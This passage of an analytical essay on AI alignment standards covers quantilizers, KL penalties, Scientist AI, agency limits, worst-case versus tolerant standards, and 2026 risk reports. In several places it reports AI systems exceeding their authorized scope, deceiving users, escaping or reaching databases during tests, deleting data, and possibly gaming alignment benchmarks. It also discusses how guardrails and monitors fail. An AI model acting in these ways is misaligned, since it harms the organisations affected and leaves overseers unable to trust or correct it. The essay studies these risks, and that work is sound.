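Here *V* is the safety threshold, and *b* is slightly above the expected reward from optimizing an unrelated objective. *D* is the KL divergence between two coins that land heads with probabilities *V* and *b*, and it grows with the number of bits needed to identify one safe outcome. The quantity *p* is the highest average chance that a capable agent could bring about any one outcome if it tried. If *p* is small, most safe outcomes will turn out to be unreachable, so the proxy has to identify many of them.

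The theorem assumes that the rewards of different outcomes are independent draws from the same distribution, so learning that one outcome is good reveals nothing about any other. It also assumes that an outcome's reward is independent of whether the agent can bring it about.

Marklund and colleagues suggest that specifying one outcome for the coding agent might take terabytes, and that the proxy might have to cover millions or billions of outcomes. But if *V* is 0.5, *b* is 0.01 and *p* is one in a million, the bound is only about 2.3 million bits, or about 300 kilobytes. Identifying a single safe outcome would take a terabyte only if about one in 2 to the power of eight trillion outcomes were safe. That might be right if every possible sequence of log entries counts as an outcome, since nearly all such sequences are nonsense. But people have built power grids so that good outcomes are easier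 to reach than bad ones, which conflicts with the second assumption.

A second theorem relaxes the first assumption by sorting outcomes into groups with equal rewards, so the agent can generalize within a group but not between groups. Here *p* is the chance of reaching a group rather than a single outcome. If a capable agent could reach some group half the time, the bound in the example would fall to about five bits. Marklund and colleagues expect generalization to help much less, because similar outcomes tend to be attainable or unattainable together. Their view seems too pessimistic for a large group such as "the grid runs normally", which an agent could reach in many ways.

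The theorem therefore shows that a safe objective can require an impossible amount of information. Whether it does for a real agent depends on how far judgments about one outcome carry over to others, and learned objectives rely on this kind of generalization.

### Goldilocks' Law

Marklund and colleagues prove that even if the designer can convey only a few bits of information, some proxy can beat the baseline, provided the agent optimizes it only mildly. They call this Goldilocks' Law.

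The agent starts with an even mixture of the best uninformed policies, and a parameter λ determines how far it can move toward policies with high proxy scores. It chooses each policy with a probability proportional to exp(λ · proxy score), as the Boltzmann optimizer does with states at the railway junction. The proof assumes finite numbers of policies and outcomes, and some chance that the starting policies differ in how well they actually do.

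For very small λ, the change in true reward is λ times the covariance between proxy score and true reward across the starting policies, so a little optimization helps if the two are positively correlated. In the yard with 1,000 settings, they are positively correlated, and mild optimization raises human value. At the four-setting junction, the covariance is slightly negative, and even the mildest optimization lowers human value.

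This is consistent with Goldilocks' Law, which states only that at least one suitable proxy exists. The law also doesn't specify which λ a developer should use. In practice, developers limit optimization by keeping a model close to its original version or by ending training early. Marklund and colleagues acknowledge that such limits also reduce how much good an AI can do, and that their theorems don't cover models whose parameters are fixed after release.

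### Drawing from the best options

Jessica Taylor's quantilizer has a numerical guarantee. *New paper* (2015), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an AI safety organization, describes the design. A quantilizer needs a trusted range of actions, such as those a person might take, weighted by how likely the person is to take them. It ranks these actions by its own objective and picks one at random from the best fraction *q*.

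No action becomes more than 1/*q* times as likely as it was in the trusted range, so expected harm can grow by at most the same factor. This bound holds for any kind of harm, including kinds that nobody thought to measure. If expected harm in the trusted range is 0.001 and *q* is 0.01, expected harm can be at most 0.1.

Suppose that all 1,000 settings in the yard example are equally likely in the trusted range, so a crash has a probability of 0.001. Suppose also that the agent wrongly ranks the crash above everything else.

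| Fraction *q* | Settings it draws from | Chance of a crash | Expected human value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | All 1,000 | 0.1% | 0.67 |
| 0.333 | Best 333 | 0.3% | 0.90 |
| 0.01 | Best 10 | 10% | 0.81 |
| 0.001 | Only the top one | 100% | 0 |

The crash reaches the bound in every row because the agent's mistake is as bad as possible. Drawing from the best third gains nearly as much as a perfect agent could and is only slightly less safe. But to choose that *q*, the designers would have to know roughly how many good settings there were. *Embedded Agency* (2019) raises the same difficulty about estimating the error and choosing an acceptable risk. It also warns that adversarial failures are especially hard to observe at low levels of optimization. A company that kept lowering *q* while results improved might therefore get little warning of such a failure.

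Repeated choices weaken the guarantee. If an agent makes three separate choices with *q* at 0.01, and harm requires one particular combination, that combination could become a million times as likely. Applying *q* once to the whole sequence limits the increase to a factor of 100, but the agent has to rank complete plans. MIRI also reports that quantilizers do badly when ordinary actions already tend to have very good or very bad effects, since a small multiple of a large harm is still large.

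A limited agent might also evade its limits by building an unlimited one. An agent that only has to reach some minimum score could build a powerful maximizer, because the maximizer would easily reach that score. A quantilizer is much less likely to do this, as long as delegating to a maximizer is rare enough in the trusted range.

### When the trusted range is an imitation

Developers seldom have an exact description of what a trusted person would do, so they train a model to imitate people. *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (Cohen, Bengio and colleagues, 2024) shows that keeping an AI's behavior close to that model's doesn't guarantee that the AI will act much as the person would.

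Suppose a human operator would never crash the trains, but the imitation gives a crash a probability of 0.001 because it can't rule one out. A quantilizer with *q* at 0.01 could then crash them 10% of the time. The usual KL penalty has the same problem. An agent identical to the imitation has zero KL divergence from it but infinite KL divergence from the operator, because the agent sometimes does what the operator never does.

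More data helps surprisingly little in new situations. Any theory of how the operator behaves has a slightly longer variant, in which the operator behaves the same way until some new event occurs and pursues maximum reward after that. No data from before the event can distinguish the two. If the longer theory takes 20 more bits to describe, an ideal imitator that favours simple theories gives it about a millionth of the weight of the shorter one. Once the event occurs, the agent can pursue maximum reward for the rest of its existence at a total penalty of only about 20 bits. Cohen and colleagues prove that simple new events become rarer extremely slowly, and they give the example of self-driving cars, which keep encountering unprecedented road conditions.

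Kwa and colleagues note that a bounded reward prevents the penalty failure they describe, but it wouldn't prevent the one Cohen and colleagues describe, because Cohen and colleagues already assume a bounded reward. Their theorem concerns an ideal imitator that no one can build. When Cohen and colleagues trained an agent with a penalty for departing from the open model Mixtral, the agent did exploit Mixtral's tendency not to rule out simple behaviour, though the result was bad rather than catastrophic.

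They propose an imitator that asks for help when it is uncertain. The agent would then avoid anything the person might not do, rather than only what the person surely wouldn't do. In theory this solves the problem, but the exact method also takes too much computation, so they couldn't test it.

### Intelligence without goals

Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, would go further and avoid building an agent at all. They divide agency into three pillars, each a matter of degree: intelligence, goal-directedness and affordances, meaning the range of actions open to a system. They argue that an AI needs all three to escape human control, so removing any one would prevent most risks of that kind. (It would not prevent accidents like those involving MCAS, which had almost no intelligence.)

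Their "Scientist AI" keeps the intelligence but has no lasting goals and outputs only probabilities. One part proposes theories that explain the available data, and another estimates how likely an answer is by averaging over those theories. People could use it to help with research, or as a guardrail that estimates the risk that another AI's proposed action would do harm and blocks the action if that risk is too high.

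In *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (2026), Bengio, Richardson and colleagues make a more formal case for the predictor. Its training data would distinguish "someone claimed X" from "X is true", so that the predictor explains what people write instead of imitating it. Its training would also never reward a prediction for its effects on the world. It could reward a sales forecast for fitting past data, for example, but not for persuading customers to buy.

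Their main theorem bounds the probability that training produces a dangerous predictor:

probability ≤ *C* · *R*

Predictors with similar training losses form a band. *R* is the largest share of dangerous predictors in any band before training, and *C* is the largest factor by which training can multiply that share. If *R* were one in a billion and *C* were 1,000, the probability that training produces a dangerous predictor would be at most one in a million.

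Nobody has measured *R* or *C*. *R* is plausibly small because serious harm would require many coordinated errors, which random predictors almost never make. *C* is plausibly small because training gives no reward for those errors, but it depends on a training process that doesn't fully exist yet. The paper sets out requirements for separating facts from claims but not a finished method. The theorem also doesn't cover honest mistakes, deliberate misuse or agents that people build around the predictor.

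Building an agent from a predictor might be easy. A user could ask the predictor what an agent would do to reach some goal, carry out the answer, report the result and ask again. The agency would belong to the user and predictor together, so a test of the predictor alone would not detect it. Bengio and colleagues discussed this way of building an agent in 2025 and proposed a second Scientist AI as a guardrail, along with laws and treaties.

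*On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (Ball, Gluch and colleagues, 2025) argues against leaving judgment to an outside filter. It proves, under standard cryptographic assumptions, that some models can receive harmful requests or produce harmful answers that no efficient filter can distinguish from innocent ones. It adds that a guardrail as intelligent as the agent it supervises makes the agent seem unnecessary, and that sometimes the only way to judge an action is to carry it out.

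The proofs use deliberately contrived models, so they rule out a universal guarantee but don't show that guardrails usually fail. The objection about redundancy is weaker, because a company can have good reasons to have an accountant approve a manager's spending even if the two are equally clever. But if some harms show up only when someone acts, a cautious predictor will have to block many useful actions or allow some dangerous ones.

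### How much agency people will want

A less agentic system reduces risk only if people choose it over a more agentic one. Grace argues that many might. A goal-directed system is valuable because it takes over high-level strategy, so its user can state an objective without working out each step. But if strong optimization of a slightly wrong objective tends to go badly, users will suffer some of the consequences. They should then prefer a moderate level of agency, as many employers prefer staff who follow rules over staff who pursue the company's success in unforeseen ways.

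Grace expects the chosen level to be higher than is best for society, because some of the harm falls on others. Suppose that agency at level *a* is worth 10*a* to its user and causes *a*² of harm to the user and another *a*² to everyone else. The user does best at *a* = 5, with a net benefit of 25. But other people then lose 25, so society gains nothing. The best level for society is *a* = 2.5, with a net benefit of 12.5.

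The argument also assumes that users notice the harm early enough to adjust. This is reasonable for an assistant that books the wrong flights, but less so for an agent that works well until a rare situation arises.

Evidence from 2026 only partly supports Grace. In Anthropic's study of coding sessions, people made most of the planning decisions and the agent made most of the execution decisions. Agency that seems moderate by this measure can still allow severe damage, because execution includes commands that delete databases. Anthropic's staff also gave Mythos Preview wider permissions than earlier models because it seemed reliable, which suggests that the preferred level of agency rises as models improve.

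Grace described how the world might look if the pressure toward agency turned out to be weak: most demand would be for systems that transform inputs in known ways, like image generators, and the few systems at least as agentic as humans would be a small part of the economy. Agents that run for many hours and carry out most of a programmer's commands don't fit well with that description of demand. Bengio told Fortune (2026) that the pressure to automate work is "irresistible" and that agentic capabilities have grown exponentially. Even LawZero, the nonprofit where Bengio develops the Scientist AI, is now researching agentic extensions of it, according to LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026).

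### Measuring and capping agency

If users would choose too much agency, regulators could limit it directly. In *Regulating the Agency of LLM-based Agents*, Boddy and Joseph (2025) propose measuring three properties they consider separate from intelligence: how rigidly a system keeps its preferences across tasks, how far it proceeds without human oversight, and how persistently it pursues a goal despite obstacles.

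Boddy and Joseph would train a probe to read each of these from a model's internal activity, then shift that activity until the reading matched a chosen setting. An operator could adjust these "agency sliders" for each use. For critical infrastructure, for example, they suggest low rigidity and independence but high persistence. After the cybersecurity incidents of 2026, high persistence looks risky, because Mythos 5 did its damage partly by persisting for nearly 1,900 actions.

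Boddy and Joseph have not yet tested the sliders. Related methods can change other traits of a language model, such as its truthfulness, so the idea is plausible. But a lower reading would be useful only if the model also behaved less agentically in long tasks, and lower persistence might simply make it worse at its tasks.

*Defining AI Agents* describes a test that measures behaviour instead, Chiappetta and Mahari's Functional Intentionality Test. It draws on American case law about intent and grades traits such as purpose and foresight. For purpose, a purely reactive system gets level 0, a system that can restate a goal but is easily diverted from it gets level 1, and one that sustains self-directed agency across contexts gets level 4. Regulators could attach stricter rules to higher levels. But the grade for purpose depends partly on resisting redirection, so a model that refuses to be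 talked into a crime may score as more agentic than one that gives in.

A company can impose cruder limits without measuring agency, such as requiring approval for deletions, restricting access tokens or ending a session after a fixed number of steps. Any of these might have contained the PocketOS agent, however goal-directed it was.

Insurance could correct the incentive that Grace describes. If the user in the numerical example had to pay a premium equal to the expected harm to others, *a*², they would choose an agency level of 2.5 instead of 5. Boddy and Joseph propose premiums that rise with measured agency. But insurers would need to know how much harm each level causes, and no insurer could pay for a disaster that affected a whole society. For risks of that size, Boddy and Joseph propose hard limits on agency, similar to those on nuclear material.

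A limit on agency gives an advantage to any developer who ignores it. Bengio and colleagues argue that competition between companies and between countries already selects for more agentic systems, and that only global coordination can stop this. They hope that countries will find it easier to agree on limits if non-agentic AI can safely provide many of the benefits of agentic AI.

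## Worst-case and tolerant standards of alignment

A regulator who capped agency would still have to decide how well aligned a system must be to operate under the cap. A system meets a tolerant standard if its failures are few, small or correctable enough. It meets a worst-case standard only if it acts acceptably in every situation that matters, however rare. Minai's bounded alignment, which requires conduct that is almost always acceptable, is a tolerant standard. Tolerance is easiest to defend when no single decision matters much, and there is a mathematical argument for it in that case.

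### Low stakes and average behaviour

In 2021 the alignment theorist Paul Christiano described a low-stakes setting, in which people care very little about any small number of an AI's decisions. They care only about its average behaviour over a period much longer than it takes to collect new data and retrain the system.

Suppose a spam filter lets through a new kind of fraudulent message until users report it and the developers retrain the filter. If each mistake does little harm, the whole episode does little harm, so the developers don't have to foresee the new fraud. They can train the filter on the cases that turn up.

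To make this precise, let the system make *T* decisions. For each one, compare its possible outputs by the expected value of what follows if the system behaves perfectly from then on. The most that the choice of one output can change this value is ρ. The delay *k* is the number of decisions the system makes before developers can use what they learned from any one of them. The low-stakes goal is for the system's total value to fall short of an aligned system's by no more than about

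ρ*k*√*T*.

The following figures assume that the constant factor omitted from the formula is 1. If ρ is 1 and *k* is 10, the bound is 1,000 over 10,000 decisions and 10,000 over a million. The total loss can grow, but the limit on the average loss per decision falls from 0.1 to 0.01. Over the first 100 decisions the bound rules nothing out, because it is 100, the same loss as getting every decision wrong.

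The total shortfall is the sum of the gaps between the aligned output and the actual one across all decisions. Retraining should shrink those gaps. For systems that learn as they go, mathematicians have proved bounds on this total that grow with √*T*, but only if the function that training minimizes is convex, or roughly bowl-shaped, which it isn't for neural networks. Christiano still expects something similar to hold for them if training can find an aligned model about as easily as a misaligned one.

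The argument also assumes that developers can score each decision correctly. Christiano studied the setting because it removes the danger of rare catastrophes and leaves mostly this problem of finding a good objective.

A tolerant standard can fail even when no single decision can do much harm. Christiano imagines a world with so many safeguards that any big change takes thousands of small steps. AI could still do enormous damage there if people couldn't understand the steps, because they would rate each one as fine and retraining on those ratings would correct nothing.

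### One expensive decision

Now suppose one decision in the million could lead to a loss of up to a million, perhaps because an agent could delete a company's database along with the backups. Each of the others can still lose at most 1. Since ρ must be at least as large as the biggest possible loss from a single decision, it rises to a million, and the bound over a million decisions becomes 10 billion. The bound is still true, but it is 5,000 times the most the company could lose, which is about 2 million. Bringing the bound on the average loss back down to 0.01 would take a billion billion decisions.

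A finer analysis could estimate the possible harm from each decision separately and get a smaller bound. But the low-stakes setting is reassuring because of learning from mistakes, and the company can't accept this mistake even once.

An AI that corrupts its own training, or takes control of the resources people need to retrain it, could postpone correction forever. Christiano's setting rules this out by assumption.

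People can do a lot to make the assumption true. Separate backups would have lowered ρ for PocketOS without any change to the agent, and a company can lower *k* by retraining daily instead of monthly. So a tolerant standard could be right for an agent at one company but wrong for the same agent at another.

### When to assume the worst

Researchers often assume that whatever can go wrong with an AI will go wrong. Shlegeris (2021) argues in *Worst-case thinking in AI alignment* that they have several different reasons for this and tend to conflate them.

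A good reason for a worst-case standard is that something may be searching for the cases where safeguards fail. If ten smart people check a misaligned AI's proposed actions for hidden dangers, the AI will probably find a danger they miss. Even if only a tiny share of possible actions would be devastating, the AI isn't safe, because it is searching for those. This reason depends on the AI's agency. A spam filter does no such search, but spammers do search for its weaknesses, so even a filter may have to withstand the worst that other people can send.

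A different reason is that training selects one model from a vast range, and most of the models in that range may be misaligned. Training isn't optimized to cause harm, so the risk depends on how common misaligned models are, not on whether any exist. If half of the models were aligned, people would have an even chance of getting an aligned one. Shlegeris admits to having confused these two reasons until shortly before writing the essay.

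Other reasons for using a worst-case standard concern where to direct research. Cryptographers assume that an eavesdropper reads every message, because a method that works under that assumption also works in easier cases. Someone who thinks disaster is unlikely may still study pessimistic scenarios because effort is more likely to change the outcome there. If the chance of success follows a logistic curve, which is steepest in the middle, a little progress raises that chance about 25 times as much when the odds are even as when they are 99 to 1 in favor.

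Some unlikely failures are also worth preventing because there are so many of them. A terrorist who joins the team that labels training data is an unlikely cause of disaster, but Shlegeris guesses that about 100 scenarios are as plausible as that one. If each independently had a 1% chance of happening, the chance of at least one happening would be about 63%.

According to the essay, Mary Phuong suggested dividing the reasons into two questions: when to believe things will go badly, and when to work on cases where they do. Only the first is directly relevant to whether to deploy a system. A laboratory can sensibly study poisoned labels and still release some models that a malicious labeller might have affected.

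### What a test can certify

The usual objection to worst-case standards is that no test can show that a system will behave well in every situation. An agent that runs commands faces an open-ended range of situations, some of which it creates. If nobody could show that any system met the standard, it would rule out every system, or people would ignore it.

A tolerant standard only needs a failure rate, but the same rate can be excellent or terrible depending on how much the system does. The table starts with a rate of one in a million and assumes failures are independent.

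| Number of actions | Expected failures at one in a million | Chance of at least one | Rate that would keep this chance at 1% | Test runs without a failure needed to support that rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.001 | 0.1% | 1 in 100,000 | 300,000 |
| 1 million | 1 | 63% | 1 in 100 million | 300 million |
| 1 billion | 1,000 | Practically 100% | 1 in 100 billion | 300 billion |

A thousand failures may be tolerable for misfiled newsletters but not for deleted databases.

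The last column is based on the probability of seeing no failures in testing. If a system fails with probability *p* on each run, the chance of *n* runs without a failure is (1 − *p*)ⁿ, which drops below 5% when *n* reaches about 3/*p*. Testers who want 95% confidence in the rates in the table therefore need about 300 times as many failure-free runs as the system will perform in use. This is feasible for a thousand actions, which require about 300,000 test runs, but not for a billion, which require about 300 billion.

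Failures of real models are unlikely to be independent. If a software update creates a situation that a model handles badly, a thousand copies may fail on the same day. The average failure rate could be the same as if the failures were independent, but recovery would be much harder.

The choice of situations also affects the rate. Anthropic's four incidents in 481 million transcripts come to one in 120 million. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) also describes a first search of roughly 141,000 transcripts from cybersecurity tests in which the company believed Claude could have reached the internet. That search found three incidents, or one in 47,000. In the UK AI Security Institute's test, Claude Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions in nine of 43 runs, or about one in five, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting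 incident* (2026).

These counts cover different models and different degrees of harm, so they aren't estimates of the same quantity. But they show how easily the choice of denominator can make a frequent failure look negligible. Alan Chan, of the think tank GovAI, has a similar worry about the tests that developers publish before a release. Gioino (2026) quotes him in *'We can't trust them completely'* as saying that the tests may not have represented where the models were used.

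Defenders of worst-case standards can answer that sampling isn't the only source of evidence. If an agent's access token doesn't permit deleting backups, engineers can know that the agent won't delete them with that token without testing its aims. Quantilizers also limit expected harm without testing the objective, though only relative to a trusted range of actions. So a worst-case standard can be practical when there are only a few outcomes to prevent and engineers can block each one. It is much less practical for a requirement like "never deceive the user", which no permission setting can enforce.

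### Whether the standard should rise with agency

Suppose that a company will accept an expected loss of *L* from a deployment. If the system takes *N* actions and each failure costs *c* before anyone corrects it, the failure rate can be at most

*L* / (*N* · *c*).

If *L* is $1,000, a spam filter that sorts 100,000 messages and costs 10 cents per mistake can be wrong one time in ten. An agent that runs 100,000 commands and loses $50,000 per failure can fail only once in five million commands. The allowed loss is the same in both cases, but the agent must fail far less often. Greater agency tends to increase *N*, because the system works for longer with less supervision, and *c*, because it has wider access.

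Switching from a tolerant standard of alignment to a worst-case one needs a reason, and there seem to be two good ones: a failure may be impossible to reverse, or the system may be able to search for rare options that testers have missed. The second reason depends heavily on agency, and the first much less. MCAS, the flight-control software on the Boeing 737 MAX, had almost no agency, so a rule that reserved strict standards for highly agentic systems would have held it only to a tolerant one. High stakes alone should therefore be enough to justify a worst-case standard.

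In practice, developers tend to rely on capability. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) states that more powerful models have required stronger safeguards and more challenging risk assessments. The company also sets thresholds, including an early warning threshold for models that automate AI research and development. But a developer can fail to notice when a model crosses one. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published in November, agrees that catastrophic risks from the models of July 15 were low, but finds it plausible that those models had already crossed the early warning threshold.

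Part of the difficulty is measurement. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentary on Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), notes that the company's best task-based tests for automated research have saturated, meaning that models score too close to the maximum for the tests to show further progress. The report lists an updated threshold for this risk among the changes since the previous report. Updating a threshold may well improve it, but a threshold gives weak protection if nobody can measure the relevant ability any more, or if the company that would have to act on it can also change it.

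A simpler rule would apply the stricter standard as soon as anyone gave a system the power to do something irreversible, which is easier to observe than a change in agency. This rule would miss the slow deterioration Christiano describes, in which no single step is irreversible. It would also miss a model that gained access nobody had given it, as Mythos 5 did when it entered a security company's database.

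### Safe because limited

In its August 2026 report, Anthropic rated the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models as low. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) reviewed that rating for METR in October, in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that the rating was correct, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, not because of safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk.

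Their review was fairly light and based only on the internal version of Anthropic's report. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review but did neither.

Anthropic distinguishes between attempting something and succeeding at it. The reviewers relied more on the models' inability to succeed than on evidence that they wouldn't try. That reassurance may not last, because a later model with the same aims might be better at concealing what it does.

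In its report, Anthropic also begins with ability, claiming first that the models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities and then turning to known and unknown misalignment. The report's limitations include the possibility that covert capabilities are stronger than the company believes, and that capabilities and tendencies could change suddenly with scale. Pan and colleagues saw such a change in their traffic simulation.

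A stricter standard could therefore apply once a developer can no longer show that a model is unable to do catastrophic harm. Until then, a tolerant standard for the model's aims is defensible. After that point, the argument that the model is safe has to rest entirely on evidence about its aims and the safeguards around it. According to METR, that evidence was not strong enough in the summer of 2026.

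Anthropic also separates reversible threats from irreversible ones, in line with the low-stakes argument. Yet for misalignment that the company knows about, or that appears only in some contexts, it concludes that catastrophic harm from internal use is "likely to be mitigated" for both kinds of threat. (It treats one reversible threat, widespread subtle underperformance, separately.) "Likely" is a reasonable level of confidence if people can repair a failure and try again, but it is rather low for a catastrophe that nobody can undo, unless the earlier steps in the argument show that an attempt to cause one is very improbable.

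In May, METR (2026) had already found that Anthropic's evidence didn't fully support its conclusion that there was very little risk of catastrophe from Claude Opus 4.6 or a weaker model automating research and development. The evidence included a survey of how people at the company used the model, but the sample was small, and the summary counted one missing answer as a "no". METR would probably have rejected the conclusion on that evidence alone, but accepted it because its own evaluations and the lack of any public report of such automation indicated that the model wasn't capable enough.

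Anthropic's risk ratings have also risen as its models have improved. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) judged the risk from misaligned actions to be "very low, but not fully negligible" for the models Anthropic had deployed by summer 2025. The commentary on the August 2026 report describes a move from "very low" to "low". If requirements had risen as fast as the models' agency and ability, the rating should have stayed about the same. The accepted risk rose one level even though the assessments became more demanding.

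### The shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra

In September 2026, OpenAI cancelled the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra after the model did badly in alignment tests. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model showed high levels of deception and was willing to go beyond what users had asked without checking back (Ray 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*). *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'* (Kanchwala 2026) reports that it did worse than its predecessor on two evaluations, one on staying within the authorized scope of a task and the other on reporting the actions it had taken.

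Gangwar (2026) notes in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* that the model was also supposed to be much better at working without human help. Its two weaknesses matter more in such a model. Someone who approves each step can see when an agent exceeds its task, but someone who returns after ten hours has to rely on the agent's restraint and on its report of what it did.

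The decision therefore fits a standard that rises with agency, but it doesn't prove that OpenAI has one, because a plain rule against releasing a model that behaves worse than the last one would have had the same result. The two rules would give different results if a new model matched its predecessor on both evaluations but could work alone for ten times as long. The plain rule would allow its release, while a rising standard would require better scores.

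A company that cancels a model's release can still use the model internally. Jain told reporters that OpenAI wants development to be safe both inside the company and when it ships a model to users. In Gioino's article, Chan warns that models inside laboratories may have had little safety testing and may run without the usual safeguards. The Claude incidents and the July escape of OpenAI's models all happened during tests. A standard that applies only at release comes too late for an agent that can reach the internet while developers are still evaluating it.

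### Two different disputes

People who disagree about whether a model is "aligned enough" may disagree about what "aligned" means or about how much assurance a deployment requires. A person's view on one doesn't determine their view on the other. One engineer might use "aligned" only for systems that never fail badly, yet still deploy a system that falls short of that standard behind strict permissions. Another might call a model aligned if it fails once in a million runs, but refuse to deploy it without overwhelming evidence that the rate is that low.

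The confidence level and the acceptable failure rate are separate settings in the testing calculation. About 3 million runs without a failure give 95% confidence that the failure rate is at most one in a million. Raising the confidence to 99.9% takes about 6.9 million runs, because it requires more assurance that the model meets the same standard. Lowering the acceptable rate to one in 10 million at 95% confidence takes about 30 million runs and requires a better model.

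Neither change helps if the runs are misleading. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, points out that there are no settled methods for measuring whether AI systems might try to undermine human control. Companies report results on alignment benchmarks, but it is hard to tell whether training has taught the models to game them. If a model behaves well because it recognizes a test, 30 million runs are little better than 3 million as evidence of how it behaves elsewhere.

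METR and Anthropic both judged the risk to be low, but in October they disagreed about assurance, meaning how well the report supported that judgment. Adopting the same definition of alignment would not necessarily have settled the disagreement.

A similar dispute concerns Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out how the company manages catastrophic risks. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, Mowshowitz (2026) reports a complaint from Nathan Calvin, a critic of the company, that the policy's third version abandons unilateral commitments to slow down or stop when there is too little assurance about risk. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, defends the change as necessary for flexibility. Inadequate evidence would be enough to halt work under the older kind of commitment, whereas a flexible policy lets the company weigh it against the disadvantage of falling behind competitors.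 The difference matters little while models are too weak to cause a catastrophe, but it could determine what happens if the evidence about their aims is still inadequate once they are strong enough.
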